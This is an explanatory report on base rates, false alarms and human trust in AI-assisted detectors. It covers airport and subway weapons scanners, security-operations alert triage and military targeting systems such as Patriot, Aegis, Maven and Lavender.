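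| Message | 70% reliable | 90% reliable | 90% reliable, 0.1% of bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: "Danger" | 50% | 79% | 0.9% |
| Binary: "Safe" | 16% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Four-level: "Danger" | 69% | 89% | 1.8% |
| Four-level: "Warning" | 41% | 43% | 0.2% |
| Four-level: "Possible safe" | 20% | 22% | 0.07% |
| Four-level: "Safe" | 9% | 2% | 0.004% |

The instructions defined "Danger" the same way in both formats, but the 70% system's "Danger" labels were right half the time in one format and 69% of the time in the other.

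With the binary alarm, the students' sensitivity was higher than the system's, by about 70% with the least reliable system and 11% with the most reliable one. With the four-level alarm and the 90% system, the students' sensitivity averaged 1.87, below the system's 2.56, so they would have done better to always follow its advice. Anyone can treat "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", so the four messages contain at least as much information as the two. The students must have used the extra information badly. Zhou suggests that it caused confusion and stress.

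Zhou recommends four-level alarms for less reliable systems and binary alarms or automated decisions for more reliable ones. The evidence for four-level alarms is weak, because they did not significantly improve performance at 70% reliability. Students in that group said they preferred the extra detail, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly between formats. Each group had only six people. Zhou also excluded one student for doing worse than the system, which makes people's use of the advice look better than it was.

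The automated decision limits what even a perfect screener can find. At 70% reliability it hides nine of every 30 forbidden items, and at 90% it hides three. Students who used the 70% system considered this unacceptable, while those who used the 90% system rated the automated decision highest. Zhou compared people's opinions of this format, but not how many items they found with it.

### New York's subway scanners

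Buyers of walk-through scanners have often had to judge them without independent error rates. In the summer of 2024, New York City tried out scanners made by Evolv at 20 subway stations. Police reported 118 false positives in 2,749 scans over 30 days, a rate of 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* (2024). The scanners found 12 knives but no guns. Police would not say whether the knives were illegal blades or permitted tools such as pocket knives (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

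An article from Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College in New York, used the same counts to report a "false positive rate of 90%". Both calculations are roughly correct, but they measure different things. The police divided the false alarms by all scans, which is close to the false-alarm rate. Roosevelt House divided them by the 130 alarms, which gives the share of alarms that were false.

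| Quantity | Estimate if all 12 knives were threats | Estimate if none were |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 9% | 0% |
| Minimum share of riders with a threat | 0.4% | 0% |
| Hit rate | unknown | unknown |

The hit rate for knives is unknown because nobody counted the knives that the scanners missed. The hit rate for guns is unknown because nobody knows how many of the scanned riders carried one. The table below gives the probability that a trial of this size would find no guns:

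| Riders carrying a gun | Scanner catches every gun | Scanner catches half | Scanner catches none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 76% | 87% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 25% | 100% |

If few riders carry guns, a perfect scanner and a useless one will both usually find no guns. Finding none would count against the scanner only if there were good reason to think that many riders were armed. The trial shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 900 scanned riders carried a gun that set off an alarm. It doesn't show how many riders carried guns or what share of those guns the scanner detected. People with guns may also have avoided the scanners, and the police statement did not include the number of riders who refused a scan.

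amNewYork reported that the Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure". The false alarms are a real problem, with about ten riders stopped for every knife found. But the fact that the trial found no guns is not evidence that the scanners missed any, nor would it have supported a claim by the city that the scanners kept guns out.

### Evolv's claims and what buyers still need

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Evolv of deceptively claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and outperform metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners. Evolv had insisted that its product was not a metal detector, but the FTC's complaint called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal, according to the EFF, a digital rights group.

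According to the complaint, a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used the knife to stab a student. One miss is enough to disprove a claim that a scanner detects all weapons, but not to estimate what share of weapons it detects. Schools may learn of a missed weapon only if someone uses or finds it, so a lack of known misses is weak evidence that the scanner works.

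Officials at the school then made the scanner more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. In a school of 1,000 students, that means about 500 searches every morning. If one of those students brought a knife and the scanner detected it, only one of that morning's roughly 500 alarms would be real. Staff who face that many false alarms may well stop searching carefully. In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to catch more knives, but said it would still miss some and cause more false alarms.

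Schools' own records do not show how many weapons the scanners miss. The school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. Its data showed that the scanners found five knives and repeatedly gave false alarms on laptops and similar items, NBC Chicago reported. Those five knives could be nearly all that students brought in or a small fraction of them.

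Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), prohibits claims about detection or false-alarm rates unless the company has competent and reliable evidence for them. It also gives some schools the right to cancel their contracts. The order does not require Evolv to publish error rates, so the company can say nothing about them and still comply, leaving buyers uninformed.

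The scanner maker Evolv gained 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026 (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform*, 2026). In June, its AI bag scanner joined its walk-through scanner as a designated anti-terrorism technology under the SAFETY Act, a US law that limits makers' legal liability after an attack (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express*, 2026). In September, the rival manufacturer Garrett Metal Detectors (2026) announced that its Paragon walk-through detector had completed a British government testing process. A school cannot learn how many knives a scanner misses from a designation or a completed test.

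Buyers could estimate a scanner's miss rate themselves by sending staff through with test weapons. If the scanner caught a particular gun on all of 30 passes, they could be 95% confident that its miss rate for that gun was below about 10%. After 300 passes without a miss, the limit would be about 1%. The testers would have to vary where they carried the gun and repeat the test for other guns and for knives. They would also have to measure false alarms on ordinary visitors at the same sensitivity setting, because a scanner can have a high hit rate at one setting and a low false-alarm rate at another even if no setting gives both.

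## Intrusion alerts in computer security

Unlike bombs in cabin bags, attacks on computer networks are common enough that the people who guard against them see real ones. Many organisations run a security operations centre, a team that watches the network for intruders. An AI detector examines logins, downloads and other events and raises an alert when one looks like an attack. An analyst then triages the alerts, closing each one or escalating it to a senior colleague for investigation. If the detector misses an attack, or the analyst closes the alert for one, an intruder may remain in the network unnoticed.

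### Why false alarms limit the detector

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gave the first clear account of why even a good intrusion detector can produce mostly false alarms. The argument, first published in a 1999 conference paper, uses an imaginary site with a few dozen users whose computers record a million log entries a day. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten entries. If the detector examines the entries in batches of ten, it processes 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000.

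| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

A tenfold fall in the hit rate lowers the share of alarms that are real as much as a tenfold rise in the false-alarm rate, because that share depends on the ratio of the two rates. But a 70% hit rate can rise by less than half before reaching 100%, while false-alarm rates can differ a thousandfold between detectors. This is why Axelsson calls the false-alarm rate the limiting factor.

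Axelsson also reviewed published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than 1 in 100,000. At those rates, only between one in ten and one in a thousand alarms at the imaginary site would be real. The best detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to the target, but it was unclear whether they would on real networks. Axelsson had assumed the base rate and called for measurements to replace the assumption.

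Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them all, even with time to investigate each one. Ignoring them would often be a mistake because even a 2% chance of a real threat can justify an investigation, as with the airport alarms. Time may be the harder limit, since the 102 alarms in the last row of the table would take 17 hours a day at ten minutes each.

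*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes policies of waiting before responding. Waiting can help because more evidence may arrive. Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. At Axelsson's site, one alarm would make an intrusion 1.4% likely, and a second alarm about the same activity would make it 91% likely if the errors were independent. The errors often won't be independent, since an employee on an unusual trip could cause both alarms. An intruder could also use the delay to steal data.

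Even expert analysts may neglect the base rate. In *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers* (2026), researchers gave a server features that suggested a vulnerability but made little sense in context, so a real vulnerability was extremely unlikely. Expert red teamers, who attack systems to test them, neglected the base rate and performed worse as a result.

### An experiment on false alerts

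*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alerts affect the people who triage them. The participants, recruited through a US university, played junior analysts. Each alert concerned a user who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time, such as Seattle and Moscow in under two hours. Participants saw the number of failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user had a virtual private network (VPN), which can make someone appear to be in another city. They also had a playbook with typical travel times and advice on judging alerts.

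Each participant judged 50 alerts, plus two included as attention checks. Half of the alerts were real in one group, and 14% were real in the other. Participants did not know these figures and received no feedback during the main task. The paper uses "false-alarm rate" (50% or 86%) to mean the share of alerts that were false, not the share of harmless events that raised an alert.

| | 50% of alerts real | 14% of alerts real |
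|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| Real and false alerts | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Real alerts escalated, mean (median) | 78% (83%) | 69% (86%) |
| Escalated alerts that were real, mean (median) | 80% (80%) | 42% (33%) |
| Correct decisions, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The paper reports that precision, the share of escalations that were correct, was 47% lower in the group with more false alerts. The difference is 47 percentage points, and base rates alone can explain it, so it doesn't show that these participants had worse judgment. The averages imply that the group with 25 real alerts escalated about 78% of real alerts and 28% of false ones. Anyone who escalated at the same rates with seven real alerts and 43 false ones would make about five correct escalations and 12 wrong ones, so only 31% would be correct. The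 group with more false alerts escalated a slightly smaller share of false alerts, about 23%.

The mix of alerts may also explain some of the extra time. It would explain all of it if people took about 24 seconds to dismiss a false alert and about eight to recognise a real one. The paper suggests instead that people spent longer verifying alerts from an unreliable system, or saw too few real alerts to learn what they looked like. Comparing the time spent on real and false alerts would help to separate these explanations, but the paper did not do this.

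The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real alerts they escalated. But each person saw only seven real alerts, so each miss lowered that person's share by 14 percentage points, and a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Real analysts may also face far more false alerts than the participants did. The paper cites research in which as many as 99% of alerts were false, and a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails when only 1% of the emails were malicious.

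### Training with common or rare threats

Dutt, Ahn and colleagues, in *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance* (2012), studied what people learn from the threats they see in training. Their 38 participants classified 25 network events in each of ten training rounds. Each round contained 13 threats (52%) for 18 of the participants and three (12%) for the other 20. After each training round, participants learned how many hits, misses and false alarms they had made, but not which events these were. Everyone then did a test round with eight threats (32%).

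| | Trained with 52% threats | Trained with 12% threats |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate in training | 83% | 47% |
| Hit rate in the test | 81% | 37% |
| False-alarm rate in the test | 8% | 4% |

The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. The paper on the 2023 experiment cites this study as showing that training with more threats also lowers the false-alarm rate, but the test results don't support that.

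An event was a threat if someone outside the company had initiated it and the detector had raised an alert. Participants had to discover this rule. According to the strategies they wrote down, people who trained with many threats often paid attention to the alerts. Those who trained with few threats mostly overlooked the alerts and relied more on whether the description contained the word "malicious", an unreliable sign. They had little reason to look for a better rule, because participants earned one cent for each correct answer in training and lost one for each wrong answer. Calling everything harmless therefore earned 19 of a possible 25 cents in a round with three threats, but lost a cent in a round with 13.

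Dutt and colleagues recommend training analysts with many threats. They fitted a model to the results and used it to predict performance when only one event in 25 is a threat. The model predicted a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16% for people trained with many threats, compared with 46% and 4% for the others. That is about ten extra false alarms for each extra threat caught, so the recommendation makes sense only if a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm, which is often true in network security.

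### Alerts get verdicts but silence does not

At work, an investigation usually establishes whether an escalated alert was real. Nobody investigates most of the events that raised no alert, so an attack among them may be discovered months later or never. Nor does anyone establish whether the alerts that the analyst closes were real.

This feedback corrects too much trust in alerts but not too little. An analyst who expects most alerts to be real will escalate them and soon find out that they are not. But if 2% of alerts are real, there is a 36% chance that the first 50 will all be false. An analyst who then decides the detector is useless and starts closing every alert will receive no more verdicts, so nothing will correct the mistake, even if the manufacturer improves the detector.

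By contrast, an analyst who trusts a detector's silence too much rarely finds out. At Axelsson's site, a detector that catches 70% of intrusions is right 99.9994% of the time when it stays silent, and one that catches none is right 99.998% of the time. Nobody could notice that difference from ordinary experience, yet the first detector would miss about 220 intrusions a year and the second would miss all 730.

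Even when missed attacks do surface, the delay makes the detector look better than it is. Suppose there are ten attacks a month and the detector catches seven. Half of the missed attacks surface within six months, and the rest continue to surface at the same steady rate. The analyst's records would then look like this:

| | Past month | Past year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 7 | 84 |
| Attacks missed | 3 | 36 |
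| Missed attacks discovered so far | 0.2 | 17 |
| Apparent hit rate | 98% | 84% |
| True hit rate | 70% | 70% |

The detector would always seem to have improved recently, because recent misses have had the least time to be discovered. If some missed attacks were never discovered, the apparent hit rate would exceed the true rate by even more.

Early experience may also have a lasting effect on trust. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people triaging alerts with an AI's help in a simulated security operations centre. Those who received misleading recommendations early often kept checking and overriding the AI even after it improved. Others, after a run of correct recommendations, accepted its advice with little scrutiny. However, they also report that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and that the AI behaved the same way for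 all participants, so the order of its errors can't explain why some people lost trust and others didn't. Participants also accepted recommendations more readily when the AI used assertive language, which doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### Why the rates keep changing

Unlike airport detectors, which look for weapons, intrusion detectors look for the actions of people who can study the detectors. Axelsson points out that the makers of a commercial detector can't hide which attack patterns it looks for, so skilled intruders will change their methods to avoid those patterns. In one large test that Axelsson reviewed, hit rates fell sharply on attacks new to the detectors.

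Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks that use a familiar method and 10% of those that use a new one. If one attacker in ten uses the new method, the overall hit rate is 86.5%. If nine in ten switch to it, the hit rate falls to 18.5%, although the detector hasn't changed. With two attacks a day, real alerts would fall from about 12 a week to fewer than three. An analyst who sees only the alerts could easily conclude that attacks have become rarer.

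Harmless activity changes too. In the 2023 experiment, the false alerts came from VPNs, mobile devices, cloud servers and unusually fast but possible journeys. A company that gives all its staff a VPN could see many more false alerts even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more log data without a matching increase in intrusions, which would lower the base rate.

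In 2026, AI has greatly increased the number of known software flaws that attackers might exploit. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the volume to AI-assisted searches for flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to changes in how organisations report flaws.

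The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has grown much more slowly than the number published. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports VulnCheck's own figures for the first half of 2026. Published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while flaws newly found to be under attack rose 10%, to 495. That is 14 for every 1,000 published, down from 27 in the second half of 2023. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco's security researchers found a similar gap. Published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%.

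If a company treats every newly published flaw as an alarm, each alarm is now about half as likely as in late 2023 to concern a flaw that attackers use. VulnCheck's ratio only roughly estimates this probability, because some of the 495 flaws were published in earlier periods. VulnCheck (2026) measured it more directly and found that attackers had exploited 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year. Both figures may be too low for recent flaws. Garrity notes that attackers often begin exploiting a flaw months or years after its publication, and that evidence of exploitation can take time to surface.

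These figures don't show how often attackers target any particular network. But new flaws give attackers new methods, and when manufacturers update their detectors in response, the hit and false-alarm rates can change again.

### When a long record is out of date

Even a long record of verdicts may mislead an analyst if the detector or the threat has changed. Suppose an analyst has checked 1,000 alerts and found that 58% were real. A change in the network then raises the false-alarm rate tenfold, so that only 12% of new alerts are real. After the analyst checks another 100 alerts, the full record would still give an estimate of 54%, and after another 1,000 it would give 35%. The last 100 alerts alone would give an estimate of about 12%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

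Giving more weight to recent verdicts would help this analyst, but it works less well where real alerts are rare. If only a small share of alerts are real, estimating that share with a standard error of a quarter of its value takes about 16 real alerts. A centre that gets one real alert a month would need about 16 months to collect them, and the attackers, the network and the detector could all have changed by then.

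### Matching displayed confidence to costs

Many detectors show a confidence score with each alert, but analysts may not know how high it should be before they act. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose converting the score into a probability of attack and recommending escalation whenever that probability exceeds the threshold explained earlier. They assume a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9.1%.

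They tested the idea on a public collection of labelled network traffic, using two standard machine-learning models, logistic regression and a random forest. No people took part. The simulated analysts simply followed one of three rules:

| Model | Rule for escalating | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Score of at least 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
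| Logistic regression | Score of at least 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Converted probability of at least 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Score of at least 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Score of at least 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Converted probability of at least 9.1% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The 70% rule represents analysts who see unconverted scores and escalate only when the score seems very high. Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that displaying unconverted scores makes decisions worse, but their simulation assumed that analysts behave this way and did not observe them. With the random forest, the 70% rule even led to slightly lower losses than the 50% rule. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan to test the display on 40 people.

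The 9.1% rule led to a far lower total loss, but it changed both the threshold and the scores, and the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. Much of the gain may come from escalating more alerts. The table also leaves out escalating everything, which would have missed no attacks and added one unit of loss per harmless case. Its total loss would have been lower than that of the 9.1% rule with logistic regression if there were fewer than 43,256 harmless cases.

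The proposal includes a safety rule that never changes a decision. The rule escalates highly uncertain alerts even if they fall below the 9.1% threshold, but it defines high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%, so every alert it covers is already above the threshold.

Calculating the threshold requires only the costs, but converting scores into probabilities requires labelled data. Both conversion methods learn from examples with true labels, which are available for this collection of traffic. A security operations centre mostly has labels for the alerts it has investigated. Analysts close most low-scoring alerts without investigating them, so the centre would learn little about what low scores mean from those labels alone.

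When a detector's scores are converted to probabilities using labeled examples from elsewhere, the results reflect the base rate in those examples. Suppose half of the examples are attacks, and the detector then moves to Axelsson's site, where 1 event in 50,000 is an attack. An event displayed as 9.1% likely to be an attack would have a true probability of about 1 in 500,000. For the true probability to be 9.1%, the display would have to show 99.98%. Correcting the display would require the site's base rate, which analysts usually don't know.

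A security operations centre could get some of the missing labels by investigating a random sample of the alerts that analysts would otherwise close. If all 300 alerts in a sample proved harmless, the centre could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of closed alerts were real. Repeating this regularly would help keep the displayed probabilities up to date. Random checks are much less practical for events that raised no alert. At Axelsson's site, with a detector that catches 70% of intrusions, investigators would have to examine about 170,000 such events, on average, to find one missed intrusion.

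## AI-assisted targeting in war

Military operators cannot recall a missile after launching it, whereas an analyst can reopen an alert that a colleague closed by mistake. Operators also have less time than analysts and often learn less about whether their decisions were right.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computers classify objects on radar and can fire interceptors at incoming missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three crew members, Fox News reported. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar.

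The Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The table treats each sortie as one harmless case, and adds an imaginary war with a hundred times as many missiles:

| | Iraq, 2003 | Heavy missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles engaged | 9 | 900 |
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 41,000 |
| Friendly aircraft engaged | 2 | 2 |
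| False engagements per sortie | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Engagements that were right | 82% | 99.8% |

The engagements outside the 82% were friendly fire, and a report by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that 18% share unacceptable. It came from two mistakes, which also work out to one wrongful firing in 20,500 flights, a rate that sounds excellent.

According to the Board, Patriot operated largely automatically and its crews had learned to trust the software, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. That trust would have been almost fully justified in such an attack, but in Iraq nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft. The 82% may overstate the software's accuracy, because it counts firings, not alarms. The Board's public summary doesn't report how often crews overruled a false classification.

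Friendly aircraft are supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal. The Board found that this system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. If 1% of friendly flights had failed to answer, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights and no Iraqi ones, because Iraq's air force was grounded. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol concluded that there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane". That rule would have saved the two fighters only if the crews had also doubted the computers, which had labelled the fighters missiles.

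Patriot crews had little basis for doubting the system. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The Board found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also eroded some of the skills officers needed to keep track of other aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

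### What Aegis recorded and what the Vincennes crew believed

On the cruiser USS Vincennes, people already had control. On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with some 290 people aboard. Its Aegis system combined radar, computer displays and missile control, and recorded its data on tape. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the tapes with the crew's accounts:

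| | Aegis tapes | Crew's report after the shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Mode II, which only military aircraft use |
| Altitude | Climbing, about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Type of aircraft | None given | F-14 fighter |

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this output, but the official inquiry contradicts them. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and an operator had labelled this one "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after take-off. Mode III signals did not prove that an aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft had sent them too. The system's data included good evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, above all its steady climb, but Aegis produced no identification for the crew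 to accept or reject.

The Mode II signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport that Flight 655 had just left. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives an F-14 as the most likely source. An operator had set a device to read signals from the airport's distance and didn't change the setting for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the signal seemed to come from the airliner.

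This one mistake outweighed a base rate that favoured an airliner. The inquiry lists ten civilian flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day, and eight F-14 patrols over the previous eight days. Before any other evidence, a departing aircraft was therefore roughly ten times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14, though the gun battle made a military flight more likely than usual. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment, so a genuine Mode II signal would have ruled out an airliner, and the crew's inference was reasonable even though the evidence for it was false.

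Experience may also have misled the crew. In the month before, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Ships mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so these figures are a poor measure of the overall mix of air traffic. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one air traffic control centre in the area in a single week that July.

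The ship's large screens could not show altitude. The captain relied on an air-warfare adviser, who relied on a petty officer's spoken reports that the aircraft was descending, although the adviser's own console would have shown it climbing. The inquiry suggests that stress led the petty officer to fit the data to the expected attack, which it calls "scenario fulfillment". Three other crew members supported the reports, but Admiral Crowe, who reviewed the inquiry as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have done so independently. Several had heard "F-14" on the same voice network, so their agreement was only weak evidence that the reports were right.

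Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude reports were decisive. General Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last one may have been. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had used only the system's data. The crew needed a display that showed the altitude directly to the person making the decision. More human control, which the Board wanted for Patriot, would not have helped.

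### Maven and the war on Iran

Patriot and Aegis dealt with objects that were already approaching, while newer systems help armed forces find targets. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, described in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. AI models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, people check the labels, and a user can then choose a weapon and order the strike. CSIS says Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

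CSIS also reports that a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. It says Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. When Al-Monitor (2026) reported on Maven's role in the war, the Pentagon and Palantir, which builds Maven, declined to comment on its performance.

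The Slop, a news site, puts Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and credits Forbes. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* presents the 60% as a result from the Iran campaign and takes it to mean that two in five targets contained serious errors. Neither article explains what was in the sample, what counted as correct or who judged it. If 60% is a hit rate, Maven misses 40% of the objects it should find, and the figure doesn't measure false targets. If it is a positive predictive value, 40% of Maven's labels are wrong. Under either reading, the figure doesn't give the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, because people review the labels first.

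The official figure is no more useful. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war and claimed all were legitimate. Yet on the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

The causes remain in dispute. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a military base, and that the school had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was probably not to blame. In a later Bloomberg investigation, summarised by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officials also cited staff cuts and overreliance on AI. That headline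 overstates the findings, in which AI was one of several causes. In October, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)).

A human decision would not show that anyone had checked the target independently, because a reviewer who consulted the same outdated maps as the software would make the same mistake. Testing the model's image recognition wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since "building" is a correct label for a school. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This will help only if the verification uses new evidence, such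 as recent images.

### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that searches data on suspected combatants and recommends people as targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the army approved wide use of the system after staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

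If the report is right, the 90% is a positive predictive value. It doesn't measure how many combatants Lavender missed, and a person with links to Hamas is not necessarily a combatant. The people who judged the sample worked for the army that wanted to use the system and may have relied on the same intelligence as Lavender.

The figure would also apply only to the cutoff in use when staff drew the sample. Kahn and colleagues consider it likely that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. If 90% of the 1,000 highest-scoring people are combatants but only 60% of the next 1,000 are, a commander who lowers the cutoff to include both groups reduces the list's accuracy from 90% to 75% without any change to the software.

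### How strikes can seem to prove the detector right

The crew of the Vincennes first reported that they had shot down an F-14, and their superiors passed this on as a confirmed kill. The mistake became known because an airliner failed to arrive in Dubai. When a strike on a house kills someone who was wrongly identified as a threat, there may be no such evidence of the mistake.

Investigations are slow even when a strike draws worldwide attention. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report on the delay and notes that an investigation into the Minab strike began in March but that no results had been released. A force that strikes hundreds of targets a day can't examine each strike that closely. If it also counts the people it kills as combatants unless someone proves otherwise, it will record most of its mistakes as successes.

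Suppose that 500 of 10,000 men in an area are combatants, and that a detector has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 400 combatants and 950 civilians, and the force kills all 1,350. Investigators later establish that 95 of the dead, a tenth of the civilians, were harmless. The force records the other 1,255 as combatants and assumes that everyone the detector did not flag was harmless:

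| | Truth | Force's records |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 12.6% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 93% |

The recorded positive predictive value depends mostly on the investigations. If d is the share of wrongly killed people whom investigators identify, then

recorded PPV = 1 − d × (1 − true PPV)

If investigators identify 10% of the civilians (d = 10%), a detector that picked men at random would have a true value of 5% but a recorded value of 90.5%, close to the real detector's 93%. If they identified half, the real detector's recorded value would fall to 65%, so better investigation would make the detector look worse even though it hadn't changed. Training the next version on these records would teach it to flag more people like the 855 misclassified civilians.

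The intrusion analysts in the previous section received unbiased verdicts on the alerts they investigated. In targeting, the verdicts on alarms are also biased, so collecting more of them doesn't help, but thoroughly investigating a random sample of deaths would. If enough evidence survived, an investigation of 100 randomly chosen deaths would find about 70 civilians.

### The case for speed

Admiral Cooper, who leads Central Command, says AI lets commanders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Suppose a detector marks 100 sites as mobile missile launchers, and 80 of them are. An hour's review would remove 16 of the 20 mistakes, but half of the real launchers would drive away during that hour.

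| | Strike at once | Strike after review |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers destroyed | 80 | 40 |
| Launchers that escape | 0 | 40 |
| Harmless sites hit | 20 | 4 |

Reviewing spares 16 harmless sites and lets 40 launchers escape. Striking at once is better only if hitting a harmless site is less than 2.5 times as bad as letting a launcher escape. That could be true if each launcher were about to fire at a city. Striking a building at once is much harder to justify, because the building will still be there after the review, although the people or weapons inside may have time to leave.

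The number of strikes doesn't show how carefully people checked the targets. In 24 hours of continuous work, 20 people could spend about 29 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while 200 people could spend almost five hours. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes former US official Steven Feldstein as saying that leaders have confused speed and scale with military victory. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as AI tools become routine, a need for speed may replace human consideration.

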